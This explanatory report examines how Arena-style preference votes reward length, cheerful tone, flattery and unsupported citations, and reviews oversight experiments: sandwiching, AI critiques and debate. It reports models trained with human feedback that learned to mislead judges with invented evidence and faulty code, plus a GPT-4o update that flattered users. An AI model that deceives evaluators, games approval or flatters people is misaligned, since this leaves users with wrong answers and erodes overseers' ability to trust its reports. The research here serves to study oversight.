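A difference of 20 tokens counts as 0.02 when the answers have 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 when they have 20 and 40. LMSYS then rescales these differences so that one unit is roughly a typical difference, which makes the four features comparable. It estimates the model strengths and style effects that together make the recorded votes most probable, and the adjusted leaderboard shows only the strengths.

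Suppose A and B split their votes evenly, but A's answers are one unit longer. LMSYS estimated the effect of length at 0.249, so the extra length would multiply A's odds of winning by 1.28 and give it 56% of the votes if the models were otherwise equal. A won only half, so B must have been stronger in other respects, and B is 43 points ahead after style control.

The table converts all of LMSYS's estimates into Arena points.

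| Feature | Effect of one unit, adjusting for all four features | Effect of one unit, adjusting for formatting only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 43 points | not included |
| Lists | 5 points | 19 points |
| Headings | 4 points | 8 points |
| Bold passages | 3 points | 10 points |

Length was by far the strongest influence. The adjustment did not change which model came first, but it moved GPT-4o-mini from sixth place to eleventh, Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth, and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth up to tenth.

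### Tone, citations and agreement

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emotional tone. An AI model sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the rate a 100-point rating lead would produce. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. LMArena suggests that the preference for very negative answers reflects users who ask a model to make fun of them and are disappointed if it is polite.

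These percentages exaggerate the effect of tone, because the more cheerful models may also have been better or written longer answers. When the researchers adjusted for the strength of the models and the length and formatting of their answers, the coefficient for a very positive tone was 0.03, compared with 0.24 for length. Emojis made almost no difference.

A cheerful answer can also be hard to check. One of LMArena's examples of a very positive tone is an answer with many emojis, which says that the actor James Dean owned a Doberman called Kirk. It ends with three sources, including the biography *James Dean: Little Boy Lost*, which it credits to William Warren. Joe Hyams wrote that book, but a voter would have to look it up to notice the error.

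References of this kind seem to win votes. Miroyan and colleagues had an AI system examine about 800 conversations with models that could search the web. It split the answers into claims, opened the page cited for each one, and classified the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. The researchers then added the number of citations of each kind to the Bradley-Terry model, as style control does with length. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

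Citations that did not support the claim therefore went with winning votes almost as strongly as citations that did, but they may not have caused the wins. A thorough answer may contain more citations of every kind and win because it is thorough. Showing people the same answer with different links would settle whether the citations themselves affect votes. The citations classed as irrelevant also included some attached to claims that strayed only slightly from their source, which even a careful reader might accept. Opening a link takes no special knowledge, so some of these votes probably reflect a lack of effort rather than a lack of ability.

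The same voters favored longer answers less in factual lookups, where the coefficient for length was 0.16, compared with 0.33 across all searches. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying style control to its search leaderboard after noticing that style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat.

Agreement with the user is harder to measure from votes, because an answer that agrees may be right to do so. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) isolated agreement by having an AI model rewrite answers so that the two versions differed mainly in that feature. They used 100 questions containing an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" People chose the more flattering version about half the time, while AI judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

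The people in this test showed no general preference for flattery. But the researchers had generated the opinions, so nobody heard their own views praised. On Arena, models praise or dispute the voter's own opinions, so flattery could well have a larger effect.

After Arena began turning some ordinary chats into battles, it also found that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Perhaps voters preferred a reply that matched what they had already read. Arena now corrects for this with another term in the equation.

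### What style control misses and what it removes

Style control can remove only the effects of features that someone has measured, so an answer keeps any votes it gains from an invented source or unjustified certainty. Unmeasured features can also distort the estimates for the measured ones. In LMSYS's results, the estimated effect of lists was more than three times as large when the equation omitted length, because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

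The adjustment can also remove credit for real quality. If longer answers win because they are more complete, the equation still attributes their wins to length. A model whose answers are one unit longer loses about 43 points, whether the extra text is padding or explains the exception that decides the tenant's case. LMSYS acknowledged this problem, citing step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate. It planned randomised trials, which could vary an answer's length while keeping its content the same.

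A longer answer has more room for mistakes. In July 2026 Arena reported that 87% of the checkable claims in its text battles were true, and that answers contained about five such claims on average. If mistakes were independent, about half of answers with five claims would have no false ones, compared with about a quarter of answers with ten. Mistakes probably cluster, so more long answers will be free of errors than this estimate. Even so, a voter who takes length as a sign of thoroughness may choose the answer with more errors.

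Arena considers it acceptable to reward style, since an answer has to communicate well to be useful. Its main worry is that a polished answer can hide a clear error. For its factuality ranking, it therefore checks answers for errors directly instead of treating length and formatting as rough signs of them.

### Why a small bias grows

A slight preference among voters for long or cheerful answers may have little effect on the ranking of models built for purposes other than winning votes. The effect is larger when developers use the votes to choose between models.

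Suppose a developer tests 27 variants of a model. Differences in quality spread their scores with a standard deviation of 30 points, and unrelated differences in surface appeal spread them with a standard deviation of 10. On average, the highest-scoring variant is about two combined standard deviations, or 63 points, above the mean. About 57 of those points come from quality and 6 from appeal.

Now suppose the answers become so hard to check that only a tenth of the difference in quality shows up in the votes. The spread due to quality shrinks to 3 points, while the spread due to appeal stays at 10. The winning variant leads the average by only 21 points, of which 19 come from appeal and 2 from quality. Surface appeal contributes three times as many points to the winner's lead as before, even though voters like it no more than they did. If experts scored the variants, they would put the winner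 about 17 points above average instead of 57.

Training can go further than selection, because it keeps changing the model in whatever direction earns more reward. At first, longer answers may earn more because they are more complete. Once a model has learned to add padding, length no longer indicates completeness, but the model is still rewarded for it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually summarised as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

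Reward models can strengthen a bias before they are used to train a language model. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from data that developers use to train reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. A reward model that learns this slight preference can score the answer with jargon higher every time the two are otherwise equal.

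The researchers then tested four reward models on the rewritten pairs of answers, comparing the models' choices with the majority choice of three people. For both jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. The study's five features, which also included length, list formatting and flattery, had a weak negative correlation overall with people's choices (-0.12) but a positive one with the choices of a strong reward model (0.36). People mostly agreed with the models about lists, though, which the models preferred in 89.5% of cases.

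Further training reduced the problem but did not remove it. Adding examples that explicitly marked the padded, vague or otherwise exaggerated answer as the worse one lowered average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which uses a reward model trained on millions of votes to give a new model a provisional score before enough people have voted on it. For models released after the training data ended, AutoEval's ranking correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. This is good evidence that AutoEval reproduces voters' preferences, including any mistakes that most voters share.

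Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist the most promising models from a large pool. A larger pool makes selection stronger, since the best of 1,000 candidates will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2 for the best of 27. A developer could run such a selection without collecting any votes. The high correlation for ordinary releases does not guarantee that the scores would remain accurate for a model trained specifically to raise them.

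### Training models to win people's approval

In the best-known experiment on this danger, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train language models to answer questions about long texts and solve programming problems. Both tasks had known answers. People then had three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct.

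People approved more of the models' answers after the training, but the models did not solve more of the tasks correctly. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions about texts and by 18.3 points for the programming problems. When answering questions about texts, the models had learned to support wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. For the programming problems, they wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and passed the simple tests people were likely to run. The training had rewarded the models for convincing the judge, which was easier than solving more of the problems, though nobody had instructed them to mislead anyone.

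The models were small and are now old. The judges had little time, though probably more than most Arena voters spend. Later work, including the judge-hacking experiment from October 2026, has found similar effects with AI judges. In that experiment, approval rose much faster than accuracy. Seeing two answers gives Arena voters some protection, but less if developers have trained both models to win approval.

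Arena's fact checks provide some evidence about models that people actually use. Most of the models that voters like best lose points as Arena gives factuality more weight. Some of this drop is expected, because a model that stands out on one measure is usually closer to average on another. The trend over time is more informative. Preference scores have risen for nearly all developers, but by July 2026 only OpenAI had steadily improved its factuality scores as well. SpaceXAI's recent models had also improved, while Google's and Anthropic's had stayed about the same for a year.

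Preference would probably rise without factuality if developers were training models mainly for approval. The same could also happen if newer models were more useful in ways unrelated to factual accuracy, such as writing better or understanding more of what the user wants. The trend does not show which of these qualities voters are rewarding.

### Llama 4 Maverick and private testing

In early April 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. Users were puzzled because they did not find it that good. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the version on Arena was "optimized for conversationality" and differed slightly from the public version.

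In the statement reproduced by Willison, LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena publicly released more than 2,000 of the battles and added Meta's public version to the site, where it ranked 32nd, TechCrunch reported a few days later. When LMArena adjusted the ranking for style and tone, Meta's experimental version and xAI's Grok-3 dropped, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. This suggests that presentation had helped the experimental version, but it does not show how much of the gap between Meta's two versions was due to it.

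Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. The researchers argued that releasing only the best-scoring variant and keeping the other scores private inflated the results of the few companies that tested many variants. They recommended that Arena publish every score and limit each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. Several of them worked for Cohere, which develops competing models and had entered some on Arena.

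LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* promised to state explicitly that every developer could test several variants. It also argued that the bias from choosing the best score "vanishes rapidly" as new votes arrive. An unsigned rebuttal, *Feedback on Figure 7*, disputed a simulation in which testing 20 variants raised a developer's best score by 100 points. It reported that the scores of 50 identical variants hardly differed, and that the 100-point gain depended entirely on how much the simulation assumed scores would vary.

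The two sides were describing different situations. Identical variants can differ in score only by luck. With 2,000 decisive votes each, the standard error of a score is about 8 points, so the best of 27 identical variants would score about 16 points too high until new votes corrected it. Gaining 100 points from 20 variants requires scores with a standard deviation of about 54 points, which means voters would have to like some variants much more than others. This gain would persist with new votes because it reflects voters' real preferences.

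The Decoder quotes Arena's team as saying that if such testing helps developers adapt their models to the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". This is true when voters can judge what they are choosing, but when they can't, testing selects the most appealing variant, as in the example above. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the scores of models tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes can correct a score inflated by luck, but not one inflated by the model's appeal to voters. Vote rigging is a separate problem because it comes from dishonest voters rather than voters who cannot judge.

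Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with public weights had received 29.7% combined. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

They see this as a sign that developers can adapt models to Arena without making them better in general. But training on real users' questions may also make a model better at answering such questions. To tell the two apart, experts would have to check whether the new answers were more accurate and useful, or only closer to what Arena users like.

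### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained that it had become too flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI said the update combined several changes, including fresher data, memory and better use of user feedback. It had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have encouraged flattery. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company said the combined changes had weakened its "primary reward signal".

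According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some of OpenAI's testers found the model slightly "off" before the update was released. But OpenAI had told them to focus on tone and style, without explicitly asking them to look for flattery, and its automatic evaluations did not detect the flattery. Positive reactions from a small group of users who tried the model persuaded the company to release it.

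User feedback therefore probably contributed to the flattery, and it was one reason OpenAI released the model despite the testers' doubts. It may not have been the only cause of the flattery, because OpenAI had made several changes at once and its account does not show how much each contributed.

The feedback came from ChatGPT users, not Arena voters, but a thumbs-up, like an Arena vote, usually records a first reaction. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Someone whose business plan gets lavish praise may click thumbs-up immediately and take a year to discover the plan's flaws.

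## What have experiments shown about non-experts working with a more knowledgeable model?

People who cannot judge an answer alone might do better with help from an AI model that knows the subject, but they may not notice when the model is wrong. Researchers have tested how well people do with this help, using questions whose answers the researchers know and the participants do not. In the first such test, people working with a model scored higher than the model alone. Later trials have mostly found that people do no better than if they had accepted the model's answers.

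### The model in the middle

The idea for these experiments came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021), she observed that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had been trained on enough text about illness to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but tended to imitate them by default. Cotra asked how people who know less medicine than the model could get its best advice and tell that they had it.

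Cotra's proposal, sandwiching, puts the model between experts, who know more about the task than it does, and non-experts, who know less. The non-experts try to get results from the model as good as the experts could. In one of her examples, researchers first train a model to translate between English and French with feedback from people fluent in both. They then try to match that model's performance with the help of people who are fluent in just one of the languages and may have only a dictionary for the other. The non-experts can also use other aids, such as models that explain technical terms, or split the problem among many people.

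Experts check the non-experts' work only after the non-experts are satisfied with it. In the medical advice example in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), the non-experts may not consult doctors or the medical literature. They stand in for people in a future where AI systems surpass the best human experts, so nobody could give them such help. If a doctor corrected them along the way, a good result might be due to the doctor. After the experts' check, researchers can improve the method and try again, but they are looking for one that works the first time, without any experts.

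To succeed, the non-experts must get results close to those the experts would get by supervising the model themselves, and must have good reason to be confident in those results. A group that gets most answers right but cannot tell which ones are right meets only the first condition.

### The first test

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, simplified the proposal in two ways. They let participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and they used an answer key instead of experts. One task used MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, so even a good reader needed the model's help.

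Surge AI, the company that later criticised Arena's votes, recruited five people for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with a chatbot's help and then another 100 without it. They could question the chatbot however they liked and reset the conversation to see whether it would repeat a claim. After each question they saw the correct answer, which helped them learn which strategies worked. A person overseeing a superhuman system would not have this feedback.

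| | MMLU | QuALITY with a five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Weighted majority of people working alone | 66% | 50% |
| Model alone, best setting | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Weighted majority of people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

On both MMLU and QuALITY, individuals using the model scored about 10 points higher than the model's best score. The largest gain over unaided work was 36 points, on QuALITY, when answers were combined by a majority vote that gave more weight to confident answers. Assisted individuals closed 55% of the gap between unaided people's scores and experts' scores on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY.

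These averages come from only four people per task. On each task, the researchers excluded one participant who had scored far above the others without help (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) and beaten the model. Such people do not fit the non-expert role in a sandwiching experiment, but excluding them also makes it harder to see cases in which the model does not help.

Participants came less close to the second part of success, well-calibrated confidence. With the model's help, their average confidence on MMLU rose from 54% to 80%. The weighted majority reached the highest confidence the method allowed, 99%, on 84 of the 100 questions, but about one in five of those answers was wrong.

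### Did people catch the model's mistakes?

Bowman's participants thought it had helped to ask the chatbot for individual facts before asking for an overall answer, and to put each answer option to it as a separate true-or-false question. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, went back to the conversations and found that on MMLU, participants had sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If questioning the chatbot had produced the gains, one might expect longer conversations to end in more right answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

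A rough calculation shows how well that strategy could work. Suppose people know 43% of the answers and guess among four options on the rest. They will be right 57% of the time, like Bowman's unaided participants. Now suppose they replace their guesses with the answers of a model that is also right 57% of the time, as the chatbot was when the researchers simply gave it the questions. They will then be right on the 43% they know and on 57% of the rest, or about 76% overall. The assisted participants scored 75%. This calculation is generous, because questions that people find hard are probably harder for the model too. Still, people could have beaten the model without spotting any of its mistakes. Their advantage would come from questions they could answer and the model could not, and it would disappear once the model could answer every question they could.

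The reanalysis is inconclusive because people probably ask more about harder questions, so long conversations could be associated with wrong answers even if the questioning helped. Recchia and colleagues also found no such pattern on QuALITY, where the gains were larger. There, participants could check a claim by asking the chatbot for a quotation and searching the story for it.

### Questioning the model

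Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies of their own, using questions on which participants' existing knowledge would help them little. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one apiece on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right for exactly three of each person's four, and told participants that the model was usually but not always right.

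Participants first gave their own guess, then questioned GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. They used tips from Bowman's participants but no outside sources, and spent about seven minutes on each question. Half of them first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. The researchers hoped this would reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes.

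Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its direct answer every time. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

Participants lost more right answers by doubting the model than they gained. The model was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, one for each participant, and participants still reached the right answer on 72 of these. But they failed to reach it on about 100 of the 576 questions the model got right.

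The researchers read the 72 conversations in which people had avoided the model's mistake. In 20 of them, the chatbot had given the right answer this time. In 40, participants had caught it contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both. So people caught about a fifth of the model's mistakes by asking good questions. But looking for contradictions would not reveal a mistake if the model's answers were consistent with each other.

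### Why the same skill can stop helping

Suppose a judge reviews a model's answers to two-option questions, and rejecting an answer means choosing the other option. The judge rejects 60% of the model's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If the model is right 75% of the time, then in every 100 questions the judge corrects 15 answers and spoils 7.5, for a final accuracy of 82.5%. If the model is right 95% of the time, the judge corrects 3 answers and spoils 9.5, and final accuracy is 88.5%, lower than the model's own 95%. The judge is equally good at spotting mistakes in both cases, but in the second would score higher by accepting every answer.

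Evidence from other fields fits this pattern. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. On average, people and AI systems working together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together helped when the people were better than the AI and usually hurt when the AI was better.

A person who wants the most right answers should therefore defer to the model more as it improves. But someone who always defers would also accept every answer from a model that had become worse or learned to mislead. So Recchia and colleagues argue that an oversight method should have to do better than always deferring, and that researchers should test it separately on the questions the model gets wrong.

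### Looking things up

The second study gave people much better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 a question. The questions again covered law, medicine and Lojban. After making a first guess, participants read an answer by GPT-4 that explained its reasoning and was right 75% of the time. They then had about 20 minutes to research the question online without using AI. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up.

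People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, so the list did not help. Neither group did better than they would have by simply deferring to the model. The list may have been too poor to help, since experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a helpful direction.

Participants also recorded their confidence before reading GPT-4's answer, after reading it and after their research. Reading the answer made them more confident in it, and research made them more confident still, even when the answer was wrong. The pattern was the same among participants who earned an extra $15 for every correct answer. The research helped somewhat, because it raised confidence less for wrong answers than for right ones.

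Recchia and colleagues attribute the misplaced confidence to confirmation bias. They suggest that participants may have trusted GPT-4's conclusion more whenever they found support for any claim in its answer. For example, a wrong answer about a contract can describe three legal rules correctly and then misapply one of them. Someone who looks up the rules will find that all three are real and may then trust the wrong conclusion.

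Misleading web pages could have the same effect on people with no bias. One could separate the two explanations by having a second group research the same questions without seeing the model's answer, then comparing how often each group comes to believe the same mistakes. The researchers did have ten people work without AI, and this group was right 73% of the time, about as often as the others. Two of the ten scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while another two scored only 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, and the researchers did not assign them at random, but these results show no sign that seeing the model's answer helped people who could search the web.

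### Trials published in 2026

More recent trials have used stronger models, though none used the ones that led Arena's ranking in late 2026. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) ran the trial closest to Cotra's proposal, reported in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. In their setup, a user with no technical training wants a website, and a model has to write the detailed requirements that a professional would produce. The system breaks the job into small parts and asks the user simple multiple-choice questions about each, rather than asking for a full description. The user can also reply "don't know" or "don't care".

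The researchers took their target requirements from real websites and measured what share of them each document met. With GPT-5 as the writer, the share rose from 50% after an ordinary conversation to 67% with the structured questions. It rose from 36% to 55% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 57% to 62% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Gemini and Claude, an ordinary conversation gave worse results than using the user's initial request alone.

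However, an AI model played the user in these tests, and another AI model graded the documents. Only one human non-expert took part, working through ten cases. That person's documents also improved as the questions continued, but a sample of one is too small to establish how well the method works for people in general.

In a much larger trial, using a model did not help. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be causing them and what to do. Some people used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024, and a control group used other sources. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a model. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do, with an overall success rate of 43%.

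Misplaced trust was only part of the problem. According to a press release from Nature Asia (2026), the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that people often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models also made misleading statements. A model with extensive medical knowledge can still give poor advice if the patient leaves out an important symptom.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger benefit. The study measured how much AI helps beginners, so it was not a sandwiching trial. Beginners who could use several models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were about four times as accurate on difficult biology problems as beginners who had only the internet. The beginners with AI also outscored experts on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison, although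 the experts worked without AI and had at most half an hour per question. But the models alone often scored higher than the beginners using them.

How much a model helps people thus depends heavily on what they could have done without it. Recchia's freelancers could find about as much on the web as GPT-4 told them, but Zhang's beginners could not. Neither trial provides clear evidence that people improved on the models' answers.

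### From these trials to leaderboards

Arena voters are in much the same position as the unaided participants who served as controls in these trials. The site offers them no training, research time or expert advice. They can question the models, but they typically ask only one question per battle, while Bowman's participants sent about five messages for each exam question.

In Recchia's first study, people who had read arguments for both sides were better at avoiding the model's mistakes. Debate experiments extend this by having models argue opposite sides. Arena voters also see two answers, but the models aren't assigned opposite sides. If both make the same mistake, their agreement will make it more convincing.

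A leaderboard also lacks the experts who check non-experts' conclusions in a sandwiching experiment, although experts could check a sample of its battles. In Recchia's second study, the researchers could tell that people had become more confident in wrong answers only because they had an answer key. Without it, they would have seen participants do 20 minutes of research and become more confident that the model was right, which looks like successful checking.

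Like the participants in these studies, voters know that models are usually right, and a quick check will tend to confirm it. If one of an answer's five claims is false, a voter who checks one claim at random has an 80% chance of picking a true one, and may then trust the other four.

Trust in AI doesn't help voters choose between two models, though. They may guess, or choose whichever answer looks more trustworthy.

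The accuracy figures do not apply to Arena, because researchers chose most of these questions to be too hard for the participants, while Arena's users ask their own. Most of the trials also scored people on whether they found a correct answer, whereas a vote can just express a preference.

The website trial is closer to voting in this respect, because the user decides what the website should do. Ordinary conversation still missed 43% to 64% of the requirements, and specific questions uncovered more of them. Voters are also the best judges of what they need, but after one short exchange they may vote based only on the needs they have thought of so far.

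## Do AI critiques and debates make lay judges more accurate?

AI critiques help people find flaws they would otherwise miss, and in several trials people chose the right answer more often after reading a debate between two models. But a critic can also invent a flaw, and a skilful debater can make a wrong answer convincing. In the sandwiching trials, participants had to find a model's mistakes by asking good questions, whereas in a critique or debate another AI looks for the mistakes and the person only has to judge whether it has found one.

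### Critiques of summaries and computer code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI language models to criticise short summaries of stories and articles. They asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked alone, while others saw eight model-written critiques that they could adopt, edit or ignore. People with critiques found about 50% more flaws, although most of the extra ones were minor.

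A longer list of flaws might just contain more false complaints. To check this, the researchers had some writers plant a flaw that was hard to spot. People found it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the complaints valid when people had critiques and 73% when they did not. The share of false complaints hardly changed, but the lists were longer with critiques, so the figures imply about 0.4 false complaints per summary with critiques and 0.2 without.

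An Arena voter instead chooses between two answers. Saunders and colleagues had tried this task first. They took the combined verdict of five unassisted people as the standard and tested whether critiques brought a single person closer to it. Critiques written by people did, but those written by a model brought only small gains that could be due to chance. The test was also poor at detecting the most valuable kind of help. If a critique exposed a mistake that most people miss, a person who believed it would move away from the standard.

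Two years later, OpenAI tested a stronger critic on computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out errors in programs. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, so that it knew which bugs a reviewer should find. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than the contractors who reviewed the code, even though they had typically used Python for five years and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

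CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people did. Reviewers who started from its critique and could delete or change its comments wrote more complete reviews than those who worked alone, and they made fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT. However, these assisted reviewers did not cover more of the serious problems than CriticGPT did alone. A critic that lists more possible problems will catch more real ones and raise more false alarms, and McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would help reviewers most.

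CriticGPT also critiqued ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a second reviewer who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers who saw no critique gave "flawless" answers a substantially lower rating only 6% of the time. Some of this difference may be because CriticGPT picked out the weaker answers, but it suggests that the first reviewers missed many flaws.

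Today's critics are much stronger than either of these, but so are the models they criticise. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but that their ability to criticise improved even faster. They did not assume this would hold for every task.

### Evidence helps more than verdicts

A critic can show a judge its conclusion, its reasoning or only the evidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared these options at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Crowd workers judged whether sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. An AI fact-checker that could search the web was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and the average worker was right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right on only 60.5% and the workers did better, so the researchers measured how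 well assistance worked on those 280.

One group of workers had no assistance, and nine others each saw a different selection or arrangement of the fact-checker's output. Only one selection clearly raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It contained search results and quotations from web pages, without the fact-checker's reasoning or verdict.

| What workers saw | Accuracy when the fact-checker was right | Accuracy when the fact-checker was wrong |
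|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Clearly lower than without assistance |
| Two opposing write-ups, as in a one-round debate | No clear change | No clear change |

Workers who saw the reasoning and the verdict did best when the fact-checker was right, but they also accepted its verdict when it was wrong. Adding a confidence score did not prevent this. Quotations helped workers when the verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong, perhaps because a genuine quotation is useful even if the fact-checker drew the wrong conclusion from it. The workers who read two opposing write-ups may have ignored both.

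The benefit was gone several rounds later, when workers from the same pool had improved and were right 82.7% of the time across all sentences without assistance. Quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate.

Before that, however, Jain and colleagues had combined people with an AI fact-checker and got more accurate results than the AI gave alone, which most of the trials in the previous section had not done. They let the fact-checker decide the sentences it was confident about and gave the rest, with quotations, to groups of workers. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone. The workers improved accuracy because they judged only the cases in which the AI was unreliable, and the AI's confidence was good enough to identify those cases.

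*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested people on questions where the model GPT-5-mini was unsure, showing them its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Almost all of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions, and they did not become significantly better at overruling wrong ones.

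Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. Some saw three possible answers from a Claude Sonnet model, in random order. On questions that the model got wrong, the majority verdict of three people was right 36.7% of the time without the model's answers and 20.6% with them. This drop barely showed in overall accuracy, which went from 62.5% to 61.7%, because people did better on the questions the model got right. The researchers did not design the comparison to establish cause and effect, but such a large drop is hard to dismiss.

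Offering several answers did not solve the problem. When the model's first choice was wrong but one of its alternatives was right, people who picked one of the listed answers chose the right one only 11% of the time in one task set and 16% in another.

### Why debate might favour the truth

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018. It relies on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*). A judge who can't check a whole argument may still be able to check the one step that the opponent disputes. Models trained to win debates should therefore learn to avoid claims that an opponent can expose.

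Debate can fail to make lay judges more accurate for several reasons. Refuting a one-sentence false claim may take two pages. The judge may prefer the more fluent speaker. If both debaters hold the same mistaken belief, neither will challenge it.

Michael and colleagues tested debate with human debaters because they were the best available at the time. Most were from New York University's debate team. Two debaters read a science-fiction story, and then one defended the right answer to a question about it while the other defended the wrong answer. The judge had not read the story but could see short passages the debaters quoted, and the software marked which quotations were genuine. The judge decided when to end the debate.

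Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for an answer assigned at random. Debates were also about a third shorter. In 46% of the judges' mistakes after debates, the honest debater had overlooked an important argument or passage, which a better debater would do less often. The adviser had obscured the relevant evidence in 52% of the mistakes after consultancies, and a better adviser might do this more often. When GPT-4 took over as debater and adviser, debate had no advantage over consultancy.

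Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found an advantage for debate with stronger AI debaters. They used similar stories, had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, and had another model pick the most persuasive one. They also trained and screened the human judges.

| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
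| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the debaters were, this time with an AI judge. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because persuasive skill helped the side with the right answer more. When a single adviser argued without an opponent, being more persuasive made the judge less accurate. This is the most encouraging result in the early research for anyone worried about models that learn to please a judge, because it suggests that persuasive skill can make the judge more accurate when the model has an opponent.

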